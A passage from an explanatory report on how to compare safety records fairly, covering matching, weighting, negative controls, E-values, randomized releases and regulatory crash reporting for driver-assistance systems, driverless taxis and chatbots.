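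The rise in automatic approval could also be a selection effect. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If those who always approve were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

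Changes to the product can also make the old pattern a poor guide to new users. For example, Anthropic made automated checks the default on most plans in August 2026, after finding that people approved 97% of requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

New users can make an agent's record look safer by giving it less to do. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the agent's longest uninterrupted runs became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the new users may be one reason, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

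Enthusiasts and experts give the agent more opportunities to do damage. In the study of expertise, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If every action were equally likely to cause damage, an expert's instruction would carry 2.4 times the risk of a novice's, and the rate of damage per instruction would fall as novices arrived. But novices may be less able to recognise a dangerous command before they approve it. If that made each action the agent took for a novice more than 2.4 times as likely to cause damage as one it took for an expert, the rate per instruction would rise.

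## How can existing records be compared more fairly?

Researchers can remove much of the bias from an existing safety record without running an experiment, but every method relies on an assumption they can't prove from the record, so it helps to try methods with different weaknesses. Using such checks, researchers have found no convincing safety benefit from driver assistance in older Nissans and BMWs, but they still find a large benefit from driverless taxis when they use a method that doesn't rely on mileage.

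### Matching and weighting

Lin and colleagues point out that dividing crashes by miles does not make two records comparable, because the miles may come from different places and conditions. Matching compares the system's miles only with similar manual miles. Weighting gives both records the same mix of miles, as Goodall did for road type and Chen and colleagues did for map cells. Analysts can also match on time, vehicle and driver if both records include them. They still have to assume that miles that look alike in the data would be equally risky without the system.

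Existing records often lack the data needed for a fair comparison. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eleven earlier comparisons of automated cars with human drivers. None adjusted for weather, traffic density or time of day, mostly because nobody had mileage broken down that way. Matching on location can still leave other differences. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared taxi services within one city, but its Uber trips were from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, and its driverless trips were from 2022 and 2023.

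Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of use in the comparison must occur both with and without the system. Suppose a system has had 10 crashes in 10 million motorway miles and has never driven in a city. Its record would be the same whether its city crash rate was 0.5 or 50 per million miles, so no weighting of the motorway miles can recover the city rate. An analyst could estimate that rate with a statistical model, but only by assuming that the system's motorway performance predicts its city performance.

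Thin overlap is almost as bad. In the two-road example near the start, the system had three crashes in one million city miles and nine in nine million motorway miles. Weighting its record to a population that drives 70% of its miles in cities gives 2.4 crashes per million miles. Despite the ten million miles of data, that figure depends mostly on the three city crashes. They are compatible with a true city rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles, so the weighted rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.4. Limiting the claim to motorways would be better.

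### The same driver, with and without the system

Comparing drivers with themselves removes lasting differences between people, such as age, income and temperament. Suppose 100 drivers each have one motorway crash, and each uses the system for 40% of their motorway miles. If the system has no effect, about 40 of the crashes should happen with it on. If only 25 do, the rate ratio is

(25 ÷ 40) ÷ (75 ÷ 60) = 0.5.

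The system appears to halve the crash rate, and careful drivers can't explain this, because they are on both sides of the comparison. But drivers choose when to use the system. The ratio of crash rates would also be 0.5 if the system had no effect and drivers drove manually on miles that were twice as dangerous. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which drivers used automation less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. GM's Super Cruise study reduced this problem by comparing drives over the same stretches of road in similar traffic.

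The results also come mainly from regular users. In the GM data, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it, and in nearly half of the rest they used it for less than 10% of their distance on roads where it worked. A comparison of each person's driving with and without a system excludes people who never turn it on.

A further assumption is that the system doesn't affect manual driving. If drivers are still inattentive just after taking over, their manual crash rate will rise and the system will look safer by comparison.

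### All equipped cars against similar unequipped ones

Researchers can compare all cars that have a system with similar cars that don't, whether or not the system was on. This avoids the bias that arises because drivers choose when to use it. If they switch it off before difficult junctions, crashes there still count against the equipped cars. The comparison assumes that the cars and owners are otherwise alike, so it fails if people who pay for the system drive differently or if their cars have other safety features.

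Counting all crashes, whether or not the system was on, makes its effect harder to detect. Interstate highways carried 26% of miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. If a system prevented a fifth of crashes while on, and drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, it would prevent about 1% of all crashes, which even a large study could miss.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims, wrote in December 2019 that early evidence indicated Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. Its 2021 studies, summarised by IIHS (2024), were less encouraging. They covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. The figures below compare claims for damage to other people's property between cars with the features studied and cars with none of them.

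| Features | Nissan Rogue | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No additional benefit | 25% fewer claims |
| The same, plus lane centring (Level 2) | No additional benefit | No significant additional benefit |

Even the 25% may not be due to cruise control. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

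HLDI's data did not include the type of road, so Cicchino used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to study rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where a benefit was most likely. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. But Rogues with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer, and the ones with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer than those.

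### Crashes the system could not have prevented

To check whether that 26% was a benefit of ProPILOT Assist, Cicchino repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use the system there, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system were responsible for the difference, most of it should have disappeared on those roads.

| Crashes | Compared with | Rate ratio on motorways (95% interval) | Rate ratio on slow roads (95% interval) |
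|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | Emergency braking alone | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | Lane-departure prevention alone | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | Lane-departure prevention alone | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Instead, the Rogues' advantage was at least as large on slow roads. Epidemiologists call an outcome that the treatment can't affect a negative control. If the groups differ on that outcome, something other than the treatment must differ between them. If that hidden difference had the same effect on both kinds of road, dividing the motorway ratio by the slow-road ratio would remove it. The result is 1.30 for rear-end crashes and 1.09 for lane departures, so no benefit remains. But by a rough calculation, the intervals run from 0.8 to 2.0 and from 0.7 to 1.7, so they don't rule out a modest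 benefit.

At night, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than Rogues with lane-departure prevention alone. Better headlights explain part of this difference, since the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights. But IIHS found that better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. The people who bought the optional system may also have been safer drivers.

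The check is limited because Cicchino had only total mileage for each group and could not split it by road type. Suppose owners with ProPILOT Assist did 35% of their driving on motorways and other owners did 26%. The rear-end ratio per mile would then be 0.55 on motorways and about 0.65 on other roads, so the system would appear to prevent about 15% of rear-end crashes on motorways. Cicchino fairly concludes that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, but her study doesn't rule one out. It also covers early systems, and newer ones may work better.

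### Struck cars as a stand-in for mileage

When mileage data is missing, a method called quasi-induced exposure uses crash data instead. If cars struck from behind are struck by chance, cars that make up 5% of traffic will also make up about 5% of those struck in rear-end crashes. The number of struck cars can then stand in for miles driven.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies this method to driverless cars' rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. It divides the number of times driverless cars struck another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about 12 strikes for every 100 times they were struck. If other drivers hit driverless cars as often per mile as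 they hit anyone else, driverless cars run into the vehicle ahead 88% less often per mile than people do.

But driverless cars might brake abruptly and so invite drivers to hit them from behind. Their struck count would then exaggerate their mileage and make them look safer. If *b* is how often other drivers hit a driverless car per mile, relative to a human-driven one, then

corrected ratio = 0.121 × *b*.

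If abrupt braking doubled the rate at which other drivers hit the vehicles, the ratio would be 0.24, still a large advantage. It would disappear only if braking multiplied that rate by 8.3, or by 4.3 at the upper end of the interval.

The paper found no sign of this bias, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% versus 65%). This is weak evidence against the bias, since a car that has just braked hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

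Waymo's published mileage allows a better check. Suppose that over some distance, human drivers rear-end another car once and are rear-ended once. Waymo's 48% reduction in rear-end injury crashes implies 1.04 such crashes over the same distance instead of 2. If Waymo's cars strike another car 0.121 times for each time they are struck, they are struck in 0.93 of those crashes, so *b* is about 0.9. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, *b* is about 1.4. The two sources cover different years and severities, but *b* is very unlikely to be near 8.

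*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, argues that the method is probably ill-suited to driverless cars. The software does all the driving, so it is hard to find a type of crash that it can't affect. The bias that Dufournet found in files of severe crashes could also arise here, because the ratio leaves out minor crashes and driverless cars may not drive at the same speeds as people.

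These are good reasons to prefer mileage when it is available. But Scanlon and his colleagues at Waymo know of no other company that has shared detailed mileage, so a rough method may be the only option for Waymo's competitors. The ratio was 0.143 without the dominant operator, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

When analysts can't measure a possible confounder, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the use of the system and the outcome to explain away the whole effect, after any adjustments already made. For a rate ratio *RR* above 1,

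E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. A rate ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. For example, if 100% of manual miles and 29% of system miles were difficult, and difficult miles were 3.4 times as dangerous as other miles, a system with no effect would appear to halve the crash rate.

| Comparison | Rate ratio | E-value |
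|---|---|---|
| Autopilot against manual driving, adjusted for road type | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| ProPILOT Assist against emergency braking alone, rear-end crashes on motorways | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| FSD against manually driven Teslas on motorways | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Waymo against human drivers, injury crashes | 0.18 | 10.6 |

An E-value is useful only when compared with the strength of real confounders. In Goodall's data, the share of miles on ordinary roads differed tenfold between manual driving and Autopilot, and those roads roughly doubled the risk. A confounder that strong could create a gap of up to 1.8-fold, as large as FSD's lead on motorways. Tesla's motorway figures already remove most of the difference in road type, but weather, traffic and drivers' choices could together have as strong an effect. It is much harder to think of a hidden factor that could explain Waymo's result.

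The E-value addresses only confounding, so it would not have revealed that Tesla was comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. It also does not account for chance unless the analyst calculates it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For ProPILOT Assist that end is 1.00, which gives an E-value of 1, meaning that the result is consistent with no effect even without a hidden factor.

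### How many miles are enough?

Even a fair comparison needs enough events. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show a death rate no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Consistent with the earlier rule for clean records, they would need about 275 million miles without a death. Even cars with an 80% lower death rate would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance.

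Showing a smaller improvement takes much longer. If *h* is the human rate and *a* the automated rate, the required mileage is

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *a*))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars are 20% safer, *a* is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and *n* is about 11 billion miles. With only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, 5 billion miles would be enough. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles at the original 80% chance.

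Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so 161 million miles are enough to show a 20% improvement in them. Waymo has driven more than that, which is why its evidence on injuries is much stronger than its evidence on deaths. Tesla's FSD mileage is close to the 11 billion miles needed to show the same improvement in deaths. Its main obstacle is now the missing death rate, though its miles also come from many versions of the software.

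Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, which also makes their figures optimistic. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars' crash records with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The contributors included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, universities and insurers.

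| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Make crashes and mileage comparable; aim for accuracy, but understate safety when in doubt; prefer outcomes that can be measured directly; transform the data where those fall short; quantify uncertainty |
| Transparency | Cite every data source; describe the data on both sides; describe the deployment; document each step; state the limitations |
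| Interpretation | Build on earlier research; ask specific questions; draw only conclusions that the design supports; be careful about applying results for minor crashes to severe ones; give incidents per unit of exposure |

The first recommendation is that the human benchmark should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because studies of automated fleets count vehicles. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. The 2023 review by Scanlon and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies based on police reports had counted crashes. Nationally, the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes, so this error alone would make an automated car that drove exactly like a person look 80% more dangerous.

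The last recommendation applies to Tesla, which reports miles per collision. Suppose a car goes 2 million miles per collision in cities and 10 million on motorways, and drives equally far on each. Its overall figure is 3.3 million, whereas a simple average of the two figures is 6 million. Averaging collisions per million miles (0.5 and 0.1) gives the correct overall rate of 0.3.

The checklist also recommends showing how much the result depends on doubtful choices. In an early Waymo study it cites, 48% of crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, so counting them could nearly double the crash rate. In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues add that companies should publish their benchmarks and reporting periods before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick favourable benchmarks or periods.

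The checklist is designed for Level 4, and the paper notes that a human who can take over raises problems beyond the checklist's scope. A driver-assistance study could follow all fifteen recommendations and still produce misleading results because drivers choose when to switch the system on.

### The same methods for chatbots

Chatbot developers can have independent judges assess a random sample of conversations instead of relying on user ratings. Sampling users first, then a few conversations from each, stops heavy users from dominating the results.

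They can then weight the sample to match the public. Suppose people under 26 make up half of a chatbot's users but 15% of the adult population. If 0.1% of their conversations are risky, compared with 0.3% for older adults, the raw rate is 0.2% but the weighted rate is 0.27%. This assumes that older people who haven't joined yet will behave like those who have. Weighting also can't represent people who don't use the product at all, or private chats that the developer leaves out of the sample.

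Comparing the same users before and after an update prevents newcomers from changing the rate, although those users' needs may change. Developers can also check an outcome that the update shouldn't affect. If an update changes how a chatbot handles distress, and flagged coding conversations then fall as much as flagged distress conversations, the classifier has probably changed, or people are using the chatbot differently.

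To learn about people who stopped using a chatbot, developers need to choose a sample when people sign up and contact everyone in it later. In the earlier example of a student survey, 8,000 students stopped using the app, including 240 it had made feel worse, and the survey missed them all. If researchers reached 500 of those who left, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 15 who felt worse. They could then estimate the total at 240, with a range of roughly 135 to 390. Some people would not reply, and those the app had harmed most might be the least likely to respond, so researchers should also report how many people they failed to reach.

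## What would experiments and staged releases add?

Matching, weighting and similar adjustments can correct only for measured differences between users. Random assignment also tends to balance the unmeasured ones. If a carmaker draws lots to decide which 10,000 of 20,000 owners get a new system, the two groups will contain nearly equal numbers of careful drivers, night workers and people in snowy towns. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be.

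But a randomized trial among enthusiasts measures the effect only on enthusiasts. Suppose a system reduces crashes by 20% among people who volunteer to test it and increases them by 10% among everyone else. A perfect trial of volunteers would find the 20% reduction. If volunteers are a tenth of eventual users, and everyone starts with the same crash rate, a general release would increase crashes by 7%.

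Randomisation can't rescue a poor measure of safety either, such as the user approval that OpenAI relied on when it tested the GPT-4o update.

### Drawing lots for an update

Companies already release many updates in stages. If keen customers go first, the first stage has the usual problems of early-adopter data. If the company randomizes the order instead, it can compare people who have the update with people still waiting, over the same weeks, so that weather and holidays affect both groups alike. But the comparison ends once everyone has the update, so a four-week release can't reveal effects that take months to appear.

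A company can learn about slower effects by keeping a random few percent of users on the old version for longer. This would also help account for the weekly drift that OpenAI's researchers found in their models' misbehaviour, because anything that changes for all users in a given week changes for this group too.

### Working out the effect of a random offer

A company can't make people use a system, but it can decide by lot who gets the offer. An intention-to-treat comparison then sets everyone offered the system against everyone not offered it, including people who accept and never switch it on. In this invented example, 40% of the drivers who get the offer use the system:

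| Drivers | Share of the offered group | Crashes per 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Not offered the system | – | 10 |
| Offered the system | 100% | 9 |
| Offered it and used it | 40% | 4.5 |
| Offered it and did not use it | 60% | 12 |

Comparing users with non-users would suggest that the system prevents 7.5 crashes per 1,000 drivers. But the people who chose to use it were safer drivers to begin with. The offered group as a whole had one crash fewer per 1,000, and only the 40% who used the system can have produced that fall, so

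effect of use = (10 − 9) ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 crashes prevented per 1,000 users.

Without the system, the users would have had 7 crashes per 1,000, not 12.

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The company chose who got the offer by lot and counted everyone's crashes, including those of people who lost interest.
- Nobody outside the offered group used the system. If 10% of them did, the divisor would be 0.30 and the answer 3.3.
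- The offer affected crashes only through use. If it came with a safety video that prevented 0.4 crashes per 1,000 drivers by itself, use would explain only 0.6 of the fall, or 1.5 per 1,000 users.
- One driver's use did not change other drivers' crashes.

Even if all four hold, 2.5 is an average for people who take up such an offer. The system might do more or less for the 60% who didn't.

Low take-up also means that a trial needs more drivers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 9 crashes per 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 148,000 drivers in each group. If everyone offered the system used it and crashes fell by the full 2.5 per 1,000, about 22,000 in each group would be enough.

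### Could Tesla's releases serve as experiments?

Tesla acknowledges that its FSD comparisons are not experiments, though with millions of equipped cars it is well placed to run one. Until it does, researchers have to look for natural experiments, in which something other than the driver's choice determines who gets the system. Tesla's free trials and its Safety Score requirement are the obvious candidates.

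In spring 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a free month of FSD for every capable car in the United States, according to The Drive's *Tesla Is Making Full Self-Driving Beta Free for the Next Month*. The trial reached owners who had never paid for FSD and are probably more like ordinary users than the buyers are. But Tesla gave it to all of them at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the trial with that of spring weather.

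Tesla could do better by comparing the change in crashes among cars that gained FSD with the change among cars that already had it, counting every mile driven in both groups. This assumes that the two groups' crash rates would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Even so, one month may be too short. Suppose a million cars gained FSD and each drove 1,000 miles that month. At one major collision per 2.2 million miles, Tesla's recent figure for manual driving, they would have about 455 collisions without FSD. If owners used FSD for a tenth of their miles, and it reduced collisions on those miles by the 58% that Tesla's raw figures imply, it would prevent about 26 collisions. Chance alone typically moves a count of 455 by about 21. Analysts would probably have to pool several trial months to detect the reduction.

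Nobody appears to have published a crash study of a trial month. The nearest thing is Roth's blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, which is about disengagements, when FSD stops driving and the human takes over. The post examines why the distance between critical disengagements fell sharply from its peak under FSD version 14.1. Only early-access drivers had that version, whereas Tesla released version 14.2 with a 30-day free trial across North America for cars with its newer hardware. The software may have got worse, or the new drivers may have changed the data. The peak may also have been due to chance, because the margin of error for version 14.1 is extremely wide.

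The Safety Score requirement for the FSD beta, which Tesla dropped in November 2022, is more promising in principle. Suppose the cut-off was 80. Drivers who scored 79 and 81 would be much alike, but only those with 81 could join. If crash rates otherwise change smoothly with the score, a jump at 80 would probably be caused by access. Dividing that jump by the difference in use between drivers just above and just below 80 would give the effect of use, as with a random offer, though only for drivers near the cut-off.

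The design would fail if drivers could control their exact scores. Someone who badly wanted the beta might drive gently until the score reached 80 and then stop trying, so drivers just above 80 could differ from those just below it. An unusually large number of drivers at 80 would be a warning sign.

There would also be few collisions to compare. If each group had 10,000 drivers averaging 12,000 miles annually, it would have only about 55 major collisions a year at the rate above. Outsiders can't do the analysis, because it requires each driver's score and crash history.

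### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of ChatGPT's effects on emotional well-being, using platform data and a randomised trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support. They also surveyed over 4,000 users.

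*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or free conversation, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

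The two methods gave different results for voice. In ordinary use, most of the emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear excess, and on several measures the text conversations were more emotional. So the pattern in ordinary use may not mean that talking aloud draws people into an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

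Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. This is the most likely explanation, but the trial also made people use voice in an unnatural way. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and about two-thirds had to discuss topics they had not chosen.

Both methods linked heavy use to signs of emotional dependence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trial's participants also chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Heavier users finished the month lonelier, but we can't use the randomisation to determine whether ChatGPT caused this.

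The same problem affects the trial's main result. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. But the assigned mode affected time spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can bring back the selection that random assignment removed. Among people who talked for six minutes a day, for example, it compares unusually keen text users with fairly typical voice users.

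Dropout is another weakness, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) are in the results. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or did not stick to the assigned mode, so this was not an intention-to-treat comparison. The nine groups stayed fairly similar in size, each with at least 99 people, which suggests that no version drove away far more people than the others. But anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them would be missing from the results, as in the Replika survey.

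The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all nine groups, and the researchers accept that holidays or the season could explain this. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI well-being tool at several universities, supports this concern, since students' loneliness fell over the semester even without the tool, though faster with it. Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), gave its comparison group word games to play instead of Replika.

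### Later trials of chatbots and medical advice

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with far less dropout. The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the British census, not just people who already liked chatbots, and 89% finished. Participants talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings so that some versions sought a personal relationship with the user and others avoided one.

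After a month, this difference had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The trial also measured how quickly first impressions fade. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A developer that tested only one session, even with perfect randomisation, would have overestimated how much more engaging people would continue to find the relationship-seeking versions.

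In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader well-being.

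Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% fully complied. Dividing by 0.81, as in the crash example, would raise the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.12. That is probably too high, because people who broke the rule once may still have benefited from using AI less.

Selection affected both who entered this trial and who finished it. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and took only those who would give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the most attached users may have refused. Then 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers reweighted the results to account for the dropouts and got similar estimates, but reweighting can't correct for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure.

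Randomised trials of language models are still rare in medicine. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* notes that more than 500 observational papers on language models appeared in 2024, while reviews kept finding a lack of trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large exception, a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes during consultations.

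The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the model and 401 to the group without it. Randomizing 103 clinicians balances the groups less well than randomizing thousands of patients would. But if patients were randomized, the same clinician would work both with and without the model, and couldn't easily ignore what they had learned from it an hour earlier.

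Clinicians with the model also wrote better records, and their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. A developer who cited only the quality of the records would have implied a larger benefit than patient outcomes support.

### When people refuse to go without

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is unusually frank about selection within its own trial, which measured productivity, not safety. From August 2025, METR paid 57 experienced software developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Developers returning from an earlier study took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

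METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

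Random assignment allowed a fair comparison on the tasks that developers submitted, but it couldn't cover the tasks they withheld. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven out of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three. If developers submit only the first seven, the trial finds a saving of 5%, when the true average is 18.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights METR's data to allow for missing tasks and gets a speed-up of about 20% instead of 6%, using assumptions that the author deliberately set high.

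Safety trials could lose people in the same way. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may refuse to join a trial that could take it away, and those are the users whose dependence matters most. Randomly offering the product to people who don't yet have it avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to give anything up, but it can't show what happens to people who have relied on the product for years.

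### Objections to experimenting on users

Phang and colleagues argue that a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt in. This is right, particularly for an experiment that might cause harm, but it means the results describe people who agree to take part.

The ethical objection is weaker when a company already plans to release an update in stages. Somebody has to wait, and choosing who waits at random need not lengthen the average wait. Releasing to everyone at once is not more cautious. Carrier Management (2023) criticised Tesla's plan to offer a free month of FSD as an escalation of risk, because Tesla had recalled the same features earlier that year. A random release to 5% of cars would have put fewer people at risk and produced better evidence. But a company should not hold back a fix it already knows is safer.

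Rare harms are harder to measure because a trial may include few or no cases. In an older field test published by NHTSA, 150 lorries with collision-avoidance systems covered more than 3 million miles without one rear-end crash of the type the systems target. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such user per week.

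Only the platforms have enough users. If OpenAI held back an update from 1% of 800 million people, about 5,600 of them would show such signs each week. That number would vary by about 75 through chance, so a 5% change, or 280 people, would be detectable. But Phang and colleagues think this kind of experiment should be opt-in, and volunteers would be fewer and less typical.

Trials can also miss harm to non-users. If cars with a new system brake abruptly and cause crashes among the cars around them, some of those crashes will be counted in the comparison group, making the system look safer than it is. Chatbots can have similar effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI model's advice about their relationships, which could affect partners who never joined the study.

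A company could catch more of these effects by randomizing whole cities instead of individual drivers. It would then have few cities to compare, and crash rates vary widely between them, so analysts would need to compare each city with its own past as well as with the others.

Finally, products change faster than researchers can publish. The OpenAI and MIT trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Its finding that people who want emotional engagement seem to choose voice may hold true longer than its estimates of each mode's effects. Developers can keep their evidence current by holding back a new group of users from each release. But to detect harm that builds up over several versions, they would have to keep one group on old software for months, without any safety improvements made in the meantime.

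## What evidence do regulators collect and accept?

American regulators collect thousands of crash reports a year on automated cars, but not the mileage needed to turn them into rates. The Dutch vehicle authority examined much more evidence, including its own tests, before it approved Tesla's FSD, but it has published too little for outsiders to check its conclusion. New laws require chatbot developers to report some serious incidents, but don't require them to report how much people used the product.

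### What American companies must report

NHTSA's crash register depends on an order that it first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and now applies to 106 carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, or if the driver tried to switch it on in that time. The rules are stricter for systems that can do all the driving:

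| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | Report the next month if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

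A customer complaint or a news story is enough to trigger the duty, even if the company hasn't confirmed the crash.

Before June 2025, companies also had to report tow-away crashes at Level 2 and every crash at the higher levels. The new thresholds are closer to those for police reports, which should spare researchers some of the sorting that Teoh and colleagues did by hand. But a fall in total reports after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds rather than safer driving. Airbag crashes were reportable under both versions, so this change can't explain the rise in Tesla's airbag crashes in 2026.

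The rule for minor damage can also skew the ratio of crashes in which an automated car strikes another vehicle to those in which it is struck. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver bumps a stationary automated car, so companies no longer report most of these. They must still report equally minor crashes in which the automated car hits something. Suppose driverless cars strike other vehicles 12 times and other drivers strike them 100 times, and half the crashes in each group cause under $1,000 of damage and no injuries. The register would contain all 12 crashes of the first kind but only 50 of the second, so the ratio would double from 0.12 to 0.24. Researchers who use the number of struck cars as a stand-in for mileage should therefore exclude minor crashes.

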